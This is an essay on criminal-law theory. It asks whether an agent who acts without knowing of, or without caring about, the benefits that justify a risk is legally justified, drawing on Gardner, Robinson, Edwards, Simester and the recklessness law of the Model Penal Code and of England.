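The asymmetry also fits awkwardly with the lawn example. A nice day alone might not outweigh an unfinished paper, so the man who mows because of the weather seems to be justified only if benefits he ignored also count. Suppose that a trial with 0.1 expected deaths could lead to both a treatment and a vaccine, each with 0.06 expected lives saved. An owner who knows only about the treatment, and runs the trial for its sake, acts for one of two reasons that together outweigh the risk, since the combined benefit is 0.12 expected lives saved. She is therefore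 justified on the account Gardner gives in the restatement. But if only intended benefits count, she is not justified, because 0.06 expected lives saved do not outweigh 0.1 expected deaths.

The two statements can perhaps be reconciled. Unintended benefits could help to outweigh the harm, but only if the agent acts for at least one of the benefits being counted. Andrew Simester, another theorist of criminal law, takes the stricter view that the agent must act for a reason strong enough to outweigh the harm by itself. The unknowing owner fails to meet the requirement on every version, because she acts only for her prize.

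### Why a banal reason can be enough

Glanville Williams objected to *Dadson* on the ground that the law of completed crimes governs conduct, not "purity of intention". Gardner thinks this sort of objection confuses being justified with deserving credit. Reasons differ in quality as well as in strength. Sometimes we have a further reason to act for a particular reason, such as supporting friends out of affection for them, or telling the truth because it is the truth. People who act for these special reasons deserve credit. To be justified, a person need only act for an undefeated reason, even a banal or trivial one.

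Gardner (2012), in *In Defence of Offences and Defences*, gives the example of people who injure others to save themselves. Wanting to survive is not especially noble, but it can justify what they do. Similarly, the firm's owner might have the disease that the microbe could help to treat, and run the trial only to save herself. She would not be acting out of public spirit, but her life is one of those the treatment could save, so on Gardner's view she might still be justified.

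It is then less obvious why the prize is not enough, because winning it is a real advantage, at least to the winner. If every advantage of the trial counted as an undefeated reason, the unknowing owner would be justified on the reasons view too.

Gardner avoids this by limiting the reasons that people may act on when they have a duty. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that a duty not to do something combines a reason against doing it with a reason not to act on some of the considerations in favour of doing it. Those considerations are defeated without being weighed, however strong they are. Gardner thinks it makes sense to exclude them because people often follow certain reasons badly, or let them distort how they follow others. A prize is a plausible example, since someone eager to win may convince herself that the microbe is safe.

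Criminal law is stricter still. Gardner says that by default it excludes every reason for committing a crime, then readmits a few, such as self-defence, the prevention of crime and necessity. The unknowing owner cannot rely on the prize as a reason unless some defence readmits it, and a wish to win prizes is unlikely to qualify.

Duties outside the law can also exclude reasons. Gardner discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family in Europe to paint far better pictures in Polynesia. Gardner thinks that Gauguin's duty to his family quite possibly excludes both his career and the value of his paintings to later generations as reasons for leaving. So a reason can be weighty and concern the good of other people, yet still fail to justify an act. An owner who cites the treatment would have to show that medical progress is a permitted reason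 for endangering people without their consent.

Defenders of the deeds view could adopt the same restriction by refusing to count certain benefits. The two views would still disagree about the unknowing owner, because on the deeds view the treatment would count for her if it was a permitted benefit.

### Cases that need no justification

On Gardner's account, motives matter only when somebody needs a justification. A legislature could define arson as burning other people's property except where the burning stops a worse fire. Jack would then not have committed arson, and his malice would be irrelevant to the charge. Gardner accepts this. He says that a legal system that wrote all its exceptions into its offences would not be concerned with justification. Its definitions would also tend to be either too rigid for unexpected cases or too vague to give people fair warning.

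Lawyers therefore have to decide whether an argument justifies an offence or shows that there was no offence. Gardner thinks that legal systems can reasonably differ on this. The reasons view alone does not settle when a court should ask about motives.

Gardner changed his answer about one large group of cases. In 2012, he wrote that he now tended to think that necessary and proportionate force against a guilty attacker does not violate the attacker's rights. The attacker's guilt removes at least some of the reasons against harming him, and perhaps enough of them that no wrong is left to justify. If so, killing Earl to save his rival would need no justification, and by Gardner's rule it would not matter that Jill shot Earl because of his nose. The same could be true of Fletcher's patient, whose doctor was trying to murder him.

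Two of the standard examples of unknowing agents would then be poor tests of the reasons view. The field trial is still a good test because the people living near it have not attacked anybody, so nothing has weakened the reasons against endangering them. Jane did nothing to lose her claim to her corn either.

### Public rules and private thoughts

Robinson regards justifications as part of the law's guidance to the public, which suggests an objection to the reasons view. If that guidance allows people to burn a field to stop a worse fire, it seems they should be able to burn one simply because the law allows it. The law could then hardly require them to act for some other reason.

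Gardner replies that a permission to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. The forest fire gives people a reason to burn the field, and the law lets them act on it. Someone who burned a field only because it was allowed would have misunderstood what a permission is. A legal duty, however, can be a reason. An officer who is required to make an arrest can cite that duty, but only if it was one of his reasons for making the arrest.

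This reply shows that a public rule can sensibly include a motive, but not that it must. People often consult permissions to find out whether they will be punished, not to find a reason for acting. A farmer deciding whether to burn a strip of corn may want to know in advance that he is safe from prosecution, and he could learn this from a test based on the path of the fire, without any inquiry into his motives.

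Another objection is that the reasons view lets the state punish people for their thoughts. According to the harm principle, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, the state should not punish immorality that harms nobody. Someone who thinks the criminal law exists only to prevent harm might argue that courts should ignore a person's reasons, since they do not change how much harm the act did.

Gardner thinks this misreads the principle, which limits what the law may forbid but does not require the law to excuse every harmful act that turns out well. Jack did burn Jane's crop, and a court that refuses him a defence is declining to tolerate that harm, not punishing him for malice alone. A man with equal malice who burned nothing would not be guilty of arson.

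The answer is fair but incomplete, because motive alone can still decide the verdict. If two farmers burn identical strips in the path of the same fire, and only one means to save the town, the reasons view would acquit him and convict the other. But the deeds view also relies on what the agent thinks, since it would still convict Jack of an attempt.

Gardner adds that even a legal system concerned only with harm should take motives into account. He argues that people who act to defend themselves prevent harm more reliably than people who act from spite or from fear of legal consequences. This is plausible, because a man defending himself has a reason to stop when the attack stops, whereas a spiteful man may carry on. Similarly, an owner who wants the treatment would have a reason to cancel the field trial if the scientists found that the microbe could not produce it, but an owner who wants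 the prize would still have her reason to go ahead.

### Is it only a rule for good deliberation?

Gardner defends his principle by saying that people who follow it are more likely to do what they ought to do. That supports encouraging people to act for good reasons, but it is harder to see how it affects an act that was right anyway. Jack has already burned the right strip of corn. If the principle is valuable only because it tends to produce acts like that one, his failure to follow it may show only that he deliberated badly. Similarly, a pilot who skips her checklist and lands safely has been careless, but her carelessness does not make it wrong to have landed where she did.

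This objection challenges Gardner's central argument, that a reason Jack did not act on adds nothing to his defence because the defence already requires him to have acted for some undefeated reason. Robinson could accept that people ought to act for undefeated reasons but deny that failing to do so makes the act unjustified. Gardner needs the further premise that a justification covers the agent's reasoning as well as the act.

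Gardner's best support for the reasons view is an analogy with justified belief. He thinks people are justified in believing something only if they have an undefeated reason for the belief and hold it for that reason. This explains what is wrong with prejudice, gullibility and superstition, which are faults even when the resulting belief is true. Suppose a detective decides a butler is guilty because she distrusts all butlers. The butler is in fact guilty, and a file on her desk contains the proof, but she has never opened it. Few people would say she was justified in believing him guilty. The unknowing owner, who has not read her report, is in much the same position.

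Robinson's side can answer that the file justified a belief in the butler's guilt, though the detective was not justified in holding it. Likewise, the odds might justify the trial even though the owner was not justified in running it. This seems a natural way to describe both cases, and it is consistent with both the deeds view of the trial and the reasons view of the owner. But a court deciding whether she is guilty of the completed offence must still choose which kind of justification counts as a defence.

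In *Reply to Critics*, Gardner later acknowledged why readers might find little positive argument in the 1996 paper, which mainly sets out a view and shows that it is coherent and fits ordinary moral experience. He thought there were few deeper truths from which to argue about questions this basic. The case for the reasons view therefore depends heavily on how well it fits particular examples. For example, if the townspeople asked the unknowing owner why she had put them in danger, she could honestly answer only that she wanted the prize.

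## When the agent knows of the benefit but acts for something else

The indifferent owner of the field trial could give the townspeople a better answer, because he knew that the chance of a treatment far outweighed the danger, even though he ran the trial only for the prize. On the deeds view, he is justified anyway. Supporters of the reasons view disagree about people like him, partly because they disagree about how weighty a person's own reason must be. Some also want to know why the person thought the reason was good enough.

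### Two readings of Gardner

Gardner's 1996 paper supports both verdicts. If it is enough to act for any one permitted reason on the stronger side, and the prize is a permitted reason, then the indifferent owner is justified, even though nearly all of that side's weight comes from a treatment he does not care about.

But Gardner also says that good results count only when the agent intended them. If so, the indifferent owner can cite only the prize, which does not outweigh the danger to the town.

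A footnote suggests that Gardner leaned towards the generous reading. In Andrew Simester's "Experiment Case", someone gives a drug for what Simester called a neutral end. Gardner replied that this end was a reason for giving the drug, and that the reason might be undefeated. If so, giving the drug could be justified, even though the motive deserved no credit.

But the generous reading would also justify the unknowing owner, because it applies whether or not the owner has read the report. The reasons view would then agree with the deeds view about everyone in the field trial. Gardner can avoid this problem by excluding the prize as a reason, as criminal law does by default. That does not help when the motive is permitted but trivial, as in Simester's objection.

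### A reason too weak to justify the harm

In *Justification and Motivation*, the Oxford legal philosopher James Edwards (2023) discusses Simester's example under the name Defender 2. An attacker runs at a woman, meaning to push her aside and kill someone standing behind her. She does not know that anyone is behind her. She kills the attacker to stop him from pushing her.

She had two reasons to use lethal force but knew of only one. A later paper, Edwards's *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025), gives the reasons illustrative weights: 100 for saving the other person, 1 for avoiding a minor injury and 99 for not killing the attacker. The reasons for using force total 101, so they outweigh the reason against it, and self-defence is a permitted reason. On Gardner's 1996 account, the woman is therefore justified in killing a man to avoid a push. Simester concludes that the account is too lenient.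 His book *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* requires a sufficient reason, one that by itself weighs at least as much as the reasons against the act. Her reason is not sufficient, because it has a weight of 1 against 99.

The argument relies on a premise, shared by Gardner and Simester, that nobody is both justified in doing something and culpable for doing it. Edwards adds that people are culpable if their act shows too little concern for those it affects, which it does if their reasoning takes too little account of those people's interests. The woman in Defender 2 treated a push as a good enough reason to kill. Saving the other person does not make her less culpable, because that person's life played no part in her reasoning.

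Edwards uses the same premises against the deeds view. In Defender 1, a woman kills a competitor for a lucrative promotion and, without knowing it, saves many innocent people. She is culpable no matter how many people she saves. If culpable people are never justified, then the good effects of the killing cannot justify it.

Robinson would reject the shared premise, since he thinks a justified deed leaves open whether the agent is to blame. Edwards assumes the premise without arguing for it. So Defender 1 gives a supporter of the deeds view little reason to abandon it, but Defender 2 is a real problem for Gardner, who accepted the premise.

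### Good reasons and bad grounds

Edwards thinks Simester's test is also too lenient. In his first case, Operation 1, a doctor operates on a patient who will otherwise soon die. She has taken the proper steps to check that medical opinion recommends the operation and that the patient consents, but in fact the patient does not consent. Edwards holds that prolonging life is not a permitted reason for operating on someone who refuses. The doctor therefore has no justification, but she is not culpable, because she had good grounds for thinking she could go ahead.

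In Operation 2, the doctor thinks prolonging the patient's life is reason enough to operate whether or not the patient agrees, so she does not take proper steps to find out. The patient happens to consent, and the operation succeeds. The doctor's reason is permitted and outweighs the reasons against operating, so she passes Simester's test. Edwards thinks she is still culpable, because she treated the patient's wishes as irrelevant. If she is culpable, she cannot be justified, by the premise that Simester shares.

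One could object that operating on a willing patient wrongs nobody, so the doctor has done nothing to be culpable for. Edwards replies that any operation is a harmful invasion of the body and needs a justification even when the patient consents. He acknowledges that he does not defend this claim in the paper.

The same problem can arise in the field trial without involving consent. Suppose an owner runs it for the sake of the treatment but never asks how dangerous it is, and would have gone ahead even if it had been likely to kill everyone in the town. Her reason is more than sufficient, since the treatment easily outweighs the danger, but she is lucky that the danger is so small.

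Edwards therefore proposes three conditions for a justified act:

- the agent acts for a reason;
- that reason is undefeated;
- the agent regards it as undefeated on reasonable grounds.

To regard a reason as undefeated, the agent must judge that the fact is true, that it favours the act, and that nothing excludes or outweighs it. Her grounds are reasonable if she makes those judgements to the standards we can properly expect of her. Edwards can then keep Gardner's weaker requirement, that the reason be undefeated rather than sufficient, and still hold that the woman in Defender 2 was not justified. As far as she knew, the push was the only reason to kill the attacker, so she could think it a good enough reason only if she gave it as much weight as his life.

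Gardner had rejected this kind of condition in his restatement. He said that it did not matter how people recognise that a reason is undefeated, and that they often do better by acting on instinct than by weighing everything. Edwards would have to allow for instincts that people can reasonably trust, such as an experienced firefighter's sense that a floor is about to give way.

Edwards explains his conditions by comparing justified action with skill. If a basketball player takes a bad shot and a freak gust of wind blows it through the hoop, the shot succeeds, but not because of her ability. Similarly, he thinks people act justifiably only when they do what undefeated reasons favour, reason competently, and succeed because of that competence.

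Edwards's view has a surprising result when someone makes a reasonable mistake and is also lucky. Suppose the scientists give an owner excellent but misleading evidence that the microbe could yield a treatment for one disease. It can't, but it has a good chance of yielding a treatment for another, which nobody knows. She runs the trial to find the treatment she has heard about. She is blameless, and there is good reason for the trial, yet on Edwards's view she has only an excuse, because that reason played no part in her reasoning.

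In support, Edwards points out that being justified seems better than merely being excused, even when nobody has done anything impermissible, as when someone goes out in the rain without an umbrella. He thinks the comparison with skill explains why, since we value success that comes from ability more than a fluke. But a shot still scores if the wind blows it in, so someone who holds the deeds view could say that the lucky owner's trial was justified and that only the credit for it depends on her competence. Gardner himself said in 1996 that an act done without any skill could still be justified.

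Defender 3 is the same as Defender 2 except that the woman knows the attacker is about to kill the person behind her and does not care. Edwards's conditions seem to justify her, because her reason is undefeated and she knows the facts that make it so. He answers that, because she does not care about that person's life, she cannot be relying on it when she decides that avoiding a push is a good enough reason to kill. She must be ranking the push as high as the attacker's life, as she did in Defender 2. By the same reasoning, the indifferent owner must think that the prize alone is worth the danger to the town.

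That doesn't follow. People can use a fact to work out what they may do even if it doesn't motivate them. A careful doctor does not operate *because* the patient has consented, but she relies on the consent in deciding that she may. The woman in Defender 3 could likewise care nothing for the stranger and still think that she may kill the attacker only because he is about to commit murder. Edwards's answer works against someone who would have killed the attacker anyway, but not against someone who first checked whether she was permitted to.

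### Justification as an excuse with something added

In 2025 Edwards argued that people are justified only if there was an undefeated reason for what they did and they would have had an excuse if there had been no such reason. He calls this "excuse plus". His example is a doctor who performs laser eye surgery without believing that the patient has consented, although the patient has. If the patient had refused, the doctor would have had no excuse for operating, so on his account she is not justified.

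Edwards traces the idea to papers that Gardner published in 2010 and 2012. Gardner still required people to act for an undefeated reason, but he now also required that they would have had an excuse if that reason had turned out to be defeated. This makes his account much less generous than the 1996 version. The woman in Defender 2 loses her justification, because she would have had no excuse for killing the attacker if nobody had been standing behind her. An officer who makes an arrest on a hunch may lose his too, even if the hunch is right.

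Edwards's own version does not say whether the agent must also act for the undefeated reason, so the indifferent owner could more easily satisfy it. Suppose the scientists had made an honest mistake, and the microbe could never have produced a treatment. If the owner had relied on their report in deciding that the trial was acceptable, he could plead that it misled him. If he would have run the trial whatever the report said, he could not use the mistake as an excuse, because it made no difference to his decision.

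Suppose courts should acquit people who have a justification or an excuse and convict everyone else. If, on this account, nobody can have a justification without meeting the conditions for an excuse, a court need only ask whether the defendant meets those conditions. The verdict would not depend on whether the trial really could have led to a treatment, whereas on the deeds view that determines whether the owner was justified.

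Simester (2025), in *On Criminal Law's Fundamentals*, finds it plausible that the question of fault comes before that of whether the conduct was permissible. But he denies that justifications are merely a kind of excuse. He cites an English case in which the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although one would die within minutes. He says the surgeons were without fault only because the operation was justified, and that otherwise they would have had no excuse.

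Edwards had considered this case in his paper, where he imagines that Jodie, the twin whom the surgeons hope to save, has an undetectable allergy to an antibiotic they will use, so that the operation kills both children. The surgeons would then have no justification, but they would surely have an excuse, since they had every reason to think they were saving her. This answers the objection that justified people may have no excuse to fall back on. Simester may still be right about the order of explanation, because it is hard to describe the surgeons' excuse without saying that they reasonably believed they had a justification.

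Edwards's paper also bears on Robinson's argument that, if Jack had no defence, the woman watching him set fire to the corn could lawfully stop him. The law generally lets people use reasonable force to prevent a crime, but Edwards holds that force is reasonable only if the person using it has an undefeated reason to use it. If the reasons for burning the corn outweigh the reasons against, the reasons for letting Jack carry on outweigh the reasons for stopping him. So a bystander who knows about the forest fire may not lawfully interfere, even though Jack is guilty.

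### Harm that is risked and not intended

The women in the Defender cases use lethal force on purpose, but none of the owners wants to hurt anybody in the town. This difference matters to Simester, who, as Edwards notes, suggests a more lenient rule in a chapter of *Fundamentals of Criminal Law* for wrongs that people foresee but do not intend. Under this rule, people need not act for a sufficient reason as long as they are aware that there is one, so the indifferent owner is justified and the unknowing owner is not.

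In *Iraq and the Use of Force*, Cryer and Simester (2006) explain why harm caused as a means and harm caused as a side effect might call for different tests. They compare two bombers fighting in a justified war. Terror Bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions plant, knowing that the bombs will also kill people who live beside it. Cryer and Simester argue that someone who causes harm as a means must be acting for the end that justifies it, and that even a good end does not justify every means. When the harm is a side effect, they think the test is whether it was reasonable to risk causing it, and all the expected effects of the conduct can count.

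The field trial would fall under the stricter rule if the firm had to make some townspeople ill to win the prize. As it is, an accident would not help the owner win.

Everyday cases give the lenient rule some support. An ambulance driver may speed through a town purely because it is his job, without caring whether his patient lives. He endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to the risk. Yet few people would say that he is unjustified but that a colleague who cared about the patient would be justified in driving the same route at the same speed.

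In *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond*, David Enoch (2006) doubts that Cryer and Simester can consistently be so lenient. They say a state would be hypocritical to defend its use of force by citing a benefit that did not motivate it. Enoch asks why citing such a benefit to offset a harmful side effect would be any less hypocritical. He also doubts that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it matters morally, because people who know what their actions will cause seem fully responsible for it.

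Simester could reply that the risk-taker is only denying that the risk was unreasonable, not claiming to have meant well. Intended harm also differs from risked harm. Someone who uses harm as a means must try to bring it about, and will try again if the first attempt fails, whereas the owner of the field trial would be glad if nobody were hurt, so it is natural to ask what an intended harm was for.

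It does not show that knowing about a benefit is enough to justify a risk. If an owner reads the report, puts it in a drawer and would have run the trial without it, he shows no more concern for the town than the unknowing owner does. Simester accepts that culpable people are not justified, so the owner's knowledge should not justify him. The ambulance driver is different because, even if he does not care about the patient, he presumably speeds only when he has one on board.

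### Mixed motives and conditions

The description of the indifferent owner leaves open what he would have done without the prospect of a treatment. Enoch thinks this can matter a great deal. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Frances Kamm: an expected effect can influence a decision without being the person's aim. His example is buying a car to get to work and to drive his daughter to kindergarten. He does not buy it in order to pay a low price, but he would not have bought it if the price had been much higher. Kamm calls such an effect a condition of the action.

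Enoch then imagines Dave, who hates Bob and would like to kill him but would never commit murder, because he knows it is wrong. Dave sees Bob about to commit a serious and unjustified assault on Andy. He does not care about Andy, but he takes the opportunity to kill Bob. Enoch thinks Dave is less blameworthy than someone who would have killed Bob regardless, and perhaps not blameworthy for the killing at all. Dave was not aiming to defend Andy, but he would not have killed Bob if doing so had not defended Andy.

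The field trial could have a conditional owner of the same kind. He wants only the prize, but he would have cancelled the trial if the treatment had been impossible, because he thinks it wrong to endanger a town for a prize. The theories imply the following verdicts on him and the other owners, assuming that the prize is a permitted reason.

| Owner | Gardner in 1996, if all reasons count | Gardner in 1996, if only intended results count | Simester's rule for risked harm | Edwards's three conditions |
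|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowing | Justified | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Indifferent, would have gone ahead anyway | Justified | Not justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Conditional | Justified | Not justified | Justified | Arguably justified |
| Wants both the prize and the treatment | Justified | Justified | Justified | Justified, if her grounds are reasonable |

If the prize is not a permitted reason, the conditional owner fails Edwards's test, because he does not act for an undefeated reason. That seems harsh, since he took the danger to the town seriously and made the trial depend on it. Perhaps the only other thing the townspeople could ask is that he care about curing people.

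When a person has several aims, Cryer and Simester disregard the impermissible ones and ask whether the permissible ones justify the act. In their example, a state responds to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait both to defend Kuwait's sovereignty and to protect the world's oil supply. By this method, an owner who wants both the prize and the treatment can rely on the treatment alone to justify the act, and wanting the prize does not count against her.

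They seem to weigh the permissible aims together, which avoids a problem with Simester's idea of a sufficient reason. Suppose an owner runs the trial for the sake of both the treatment and the vaccine, which outweigh the danger only when combined. If each reason must be sufficient on its own, she is not justified. It makes more sense to add up the benefits she is pursuing.

We can't tell whether an agent acted for a benefit just by asking whether she would have acted without it. An owner may want the treatment and the prize so much that either would have been enough for her. She would have run the trial without the treatment, but finding it was still one of her aims. Another owner might cancel a trial that offered no treatment only because he expected his insurer to refuse cover. The treatment would then be a condition of his action, but not because he cared about the town. Dave differs from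 this owner in being held back by his belief that murder is wrong.

Enoch applies the idea to Tony Blair's February 2003 speech, given before the invasion of Iraq. Blair said that the moral case for removing Saddam Hussein was not the reason for acting, but it was why Britain could act with a clear conscience. Enoch suggests that, if Blair was sincere and accurate, the humanitarian benefits may have been a condition of Britain's decision. Cryer and Simester answer that benefits which influence a decision in this way still play the wrong kind of role to justify it. Enoch replies that Cryer and Simester do not explain what the right kind would be.

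He also warns that the motives of a state are a somewhat artificial product of individual motives, institutional rules and political compromises. The same is true of many companies. A firm's scientists may work on the microbe to cure people while its directors want the prize, and it may be impossible to say which aim the firm was acting on. It is sometimes easier to find out whether the directors would have approved the trial without the prospect of a treatment, for example by checking whether they approved earlier proposals that were just as dangerous and offered the public nothing.

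## What the law of recklessness asks about the agent's purpose

If an accident at the field trial killed people, a prosecutor in most American states could charge the owner with manslaughter and would have to prove she was reckless. The usual definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Antill notes in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* that more than two-thirds of the states have adopted the Code in whole or in part.

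The definition refers to the "purpose" of the agent's conduct, which is unusual because criminal courts seldom consider motives when they decide guilt. Someone who kills a dying relative out of mercy and someone who kills for a fee have both killed intentionally. *Motivating reasons moral culpability and criminal law* quotes Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore's observation that their own theory of moral blame gives motives far more weight than legal doctrine does.

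### The Code's definition, phrase by phrase

Under the Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Given "the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct" and the circumstances known to the actor, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation.

All the owners are aware of the danger, so they all meet the requirement of conscious disregard. Robinson (2003) explains in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that the law accepts a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. A 1 in 1,000 chance is therefore arguably substantial here, because 100 deaths is a very great harm.

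The word "unjustifiable" favours the deeds view because it describes the risk, not the person who takes it. This suggests that what matters is whether anything could justify the risk, whatever the person had in mind. A supporter of the reasons view can answer that the word doesn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what can justify a risk.

"Purpose" is the word in the definition that most supports the reasons view, and Robinson takes it to mean the agent's own purpose. But conduct can have a purpose that the person doing it does not share. The purpose of an ambulance run is to get a patient to hospital, even if the driver is thinking only of his wages. Purpose is also only one of several factors the jury must consider, and the definition does not make a good purpose a condition of taking a risk.

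Because the law refers to known circumstances, the unknowing owner can cite only the prize to justify the danger. If the chance of a treatment counts as a "circumstance", the indifferent owner can rely on it, as he could under Simester's rule for risked harm.

The comparison with a law-abiding person supports the same conclusion, because it sets a standard of *conduct*. A law-abiding person who knew what the indifferent owner knew might have run the same trial for a better reason. The indifferent owner is not reckless if jurors compare only what the two people do, but he may be if they also compare what the two are trying to achieve.

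So the Code makes the unknowing owner reckless and clears the owner who acts for the sake of the treatment, while the verdict on the indifferent owner depends on how much weight jurors give his purpose. This result is awkward for both views, because on the deeds view the owner's knowledge should not matter, and on the reasons view the owner's purpose should be more than one factor among several.

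Gardner could accept this more easily than Robinson can. The Code's drafters made the lack of justification part of the offence, so an owner who took a justifiable risk needs no defence. On Gardner's account, the owner's motive then matters to the charge only if we read the word "purpose" in the statute to include it.

### Choosing the lesser evil

The Code also has a general defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, it covers conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary to avoid an evil to himself or another". That evil must be greater than the one the law defining the offence is meant to prevent, and the legislature must not have ruled out the defence.

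This wording requires a belief and does not mention a purpose. An unknowing owner could not use it, since she does not believe her trial will prevent anything. The indifferent owner could use it if he believes the trial is necessary to save people from the disease, even though he does not care whether they live. But his own view of which evil is greater does not count. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that a judge or jury makes that comparison, though the Code does not specify which.

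People who were reckless or negligent in judging their conduct necessary lose the defence against charges that require only recklessness or negligence. An owner who skimmed the report and carelessly misread the odds could therefore still face a charge of negligent homicide.

In practice, few American owners could use this defence. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any version of it, and that the states that did enact one restricted it heavily. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute, for example, requires the harm to be "imminent", which would be hard to show for a disease that a treatment might cure in ten years. It is also odd to call a trial "necessary to avoid" deaths when it will probably produce no treatment. The definition of recklessness suits the field trial better because it deals with chances. In a state without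 a choice-of-evils defence, the owner can still argue that her risk was not unjustifiable.

### The English test

The leading English case on recklessness, *R v G* (2003), concerned boys who set fire to old newspapers outside a Co-op shop and threw them under a wheelie bin. According to E-lawresources' summary, *R v G & R*, the boys left, assuming the papers would burn out. The fire spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage.

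The House of Lords quashed their convictions and overruled an earlier decision that had allowed courts to convict people for risks they had not noticed. According to the Law Gazette's report in *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the Lords thought it neither moral nor just to convict anyone, least of all a child, because somebody else would have seen the danger. They held that a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and it is, "in the circumstances known to him, unreasonable to take the risk".

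The Lords did not mention purpose. On the most natural reading, their test counts known benefits whether or not they motivate the agent, so the unknowing owner is reckless and the indifferent owner is not. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness shows that Australia's federal definition is similar, though that definition refers to a "substantial" risk that is "unjustifiable" to take.

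One could object that an owner's purpose is itself a circumstance known to him, since he knows that he wants the prize. On that reading, an English jury could consider it too. This seems strained, and the same argument would make the American Code's separate mention of purpose redundant. *R v G* is weak evidence either way, because the boys had not noticed the danger, so the Lords did not need to decide what makes it reasonable to take a known risk.

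### Robinson's prohibited risks

Robinson thinks the drafters of the American definition should have separated the question of which risks the law forbids from the question of how much a particular person is to blame for taking a forbidden risk. He drew this distinction in 1990, as one between rules of conduct and principles of adjudication, and he argues that the Code answers only the second question.

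The public therefore learns very little from an acquittal. It might mean that the risk was acceptable, or only that this defendant, given his purpose and what he knew, was not badly at fault. Some of the Code's other offences refer only to a "substantial risk" or a "danger", words that don't direct a court to weigh the benefits. Robinson also cites research showing that people overestimate how likely a harm was once it has happened. Jurors who had just heard about 100 deaths would probably struggle to believe that the chance had been 1 in 1,000.

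He proposes to fix this by first defining a "prohibited risk". A risk is prohibited if it is substantial and unjustified, which means that creating it falls short of a reasonable person's standard of care, given its nature, degree and circumstances. This definition uses the Code's language but omits the actor's purpose and knowledge. Those remain in his definition of recklessness, which a court would consider only after the prosecution had proved that the risk was prohibited. His draft also exempts risks that people commonly take and generally regard as lawful, which would cover the driver on the way to buy milk.

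Purpose can then affect blame without affecting what is forbidden. Suppose a trial had so little chance of producing a treatment that it was a prohibited risk whoever ran it. An owner who ran it hoping to cure people might still deserve less blame than one who wanted a trophy, and a jury might find that the first owner had not deviated grossly from the proper standard.

This scheme treats the unknowing owner much more leniently than the Code does. Robinson imagines a road past a school where drivers may drive at 50 miles per hour if the children are indoors, but only 30 if they are out for recess. A driver goes past at 50, wrongly believing the children are outside, and accidentally kills a pupil who has skipped class. Under the Code he is guilty of manslaughter. Robinson thinks he is guilty at most of some kind of attempt, because driving at 50 past an empty playground was not a prohibited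 risk.

In a footnote, Robinson compares such cases to the case of the unknowing agent. The owner who has not read the report likewise believes she is taking an indefensible risk when the odds actually justify it. Under the grading he sketches, she would be guilty of attempted endangerment, a minor misdemeanour, whether or not anybody died. In the few states that recognise attempted manslaughter, prosecutors might try that charge. But if her trial killed 100 people and produced nothing, many would find it hard to accept that the law should treat her so mildly.

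### The hospital and the explosives club

To show that benefits matter, Robinson says that the dangers of dynamiting may be justified "in order to build a hospital" but perhaps not "in order to entertain an explosives club". Both times, "in order to" describes somebody's purpose. If the difference between the cases is what the people using the dynamite want, he has put purpose back into the definition of a prohibited risk.

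Robinson's example does not depend on anybody's motive, as we can see by separating the purpose from the benefit. Suppose the hospital's builders hire the explosives club to clear the site, and the members do the work only because they love loud bangs. The hospital still gets built, so on Robinson's principles the blasting is allowed. Now suppose a philanthropist dynamites a hillside to make room for a hospital, but the ground there could never support a building. Her purpose is admirable, but the blasting has no benefit, so Robinson should say that the risk is prohibited. He could therefore drop the references to purpose and contrast blasting that clears the ground for a hospital with blasting that only puts on a show.

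Purpose still matters indirectly, because the agent's intentions are evidence of how large the benefit is likely to be. When the dynamite goes off, the hospital has not been built, and whether it ever will be depends largely on what the people in charge of the site plan to do next. Similarly, the scientists' odds in the field trial assume that somebody will develop the treatment if the microbe works. An owner who wants only the prize might collect it and never use the data, in which case the chance of saving anyone is much lower.

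A supporter of the deeds view can accept this, since the owner's intentions then matter only because they help predict what will happen. A contract obliging the firm to give its results to a hospital would raise the odds of the benefit just as much as a conscientious owner would. But because intentions can affect those odds, a court applying Robinson's definition could not always ignore motives, especially when the benefit is years away and depends on the choices of the person who took the risk.

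### Weighing the risk against the agent's reasons

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, with Stephen Morse, start from the agent instead. They would replace the whole list of crimes with a single rule against taking risks for insufficient reasons. Holly Lawford-Smith, who reviewed the book, explains their method with the book's metaphor of a scale. The risks the agent believes she is imposing go on one side, and her reasons for imposing them go on the other. The court then decides whether those reasons justify the risks, so an owner's opinion that a trophy is worth a hundred lives does not count in her favor.

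Whether the treatment counts in the indifferent owner's favor depends on what counts as his reason. Some of the book's wording suggests that his reason must be one that motivates him. The book's basic rule refers to the interests a person is "attempting to advance", and he is not attempting to advance anyone's health. But the book's model jury instruction, which Simons (2010) reprints in his review, *Retributivism Refined*, defines an actor's reasons more broadly, to include both those that motivate him and "any other reason that might justify his conduct of which he is aware".

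The instruction is a better guide to the authors' position than the basic rule, because the instruction defines the term for a jury and the rule is a summary. The agent therefore only has to know of a reason for it to count. Jurors weigh each reason by its force and by how likely the agent thought the facts behind it were to be true. The indifferent owner accepted the scientists' odds, so he can count the treatment in full. The unknowing owner can count only her prize, and she is reckless. The authors think results should not affect punishment, so she would deserve the same sentence whether or not the trial killed anyone.

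This may seem to conflict with the rest of Alexander and Ferzan's theory. In *Moral Ignorance* (2018), they base their account of crime on the claim that people deserve punishment when they knowingly impose risks in a way that shows insufficient concern for others. The indifferent owner has no concern for the people the treatment would save, and perhaps none for the town either.

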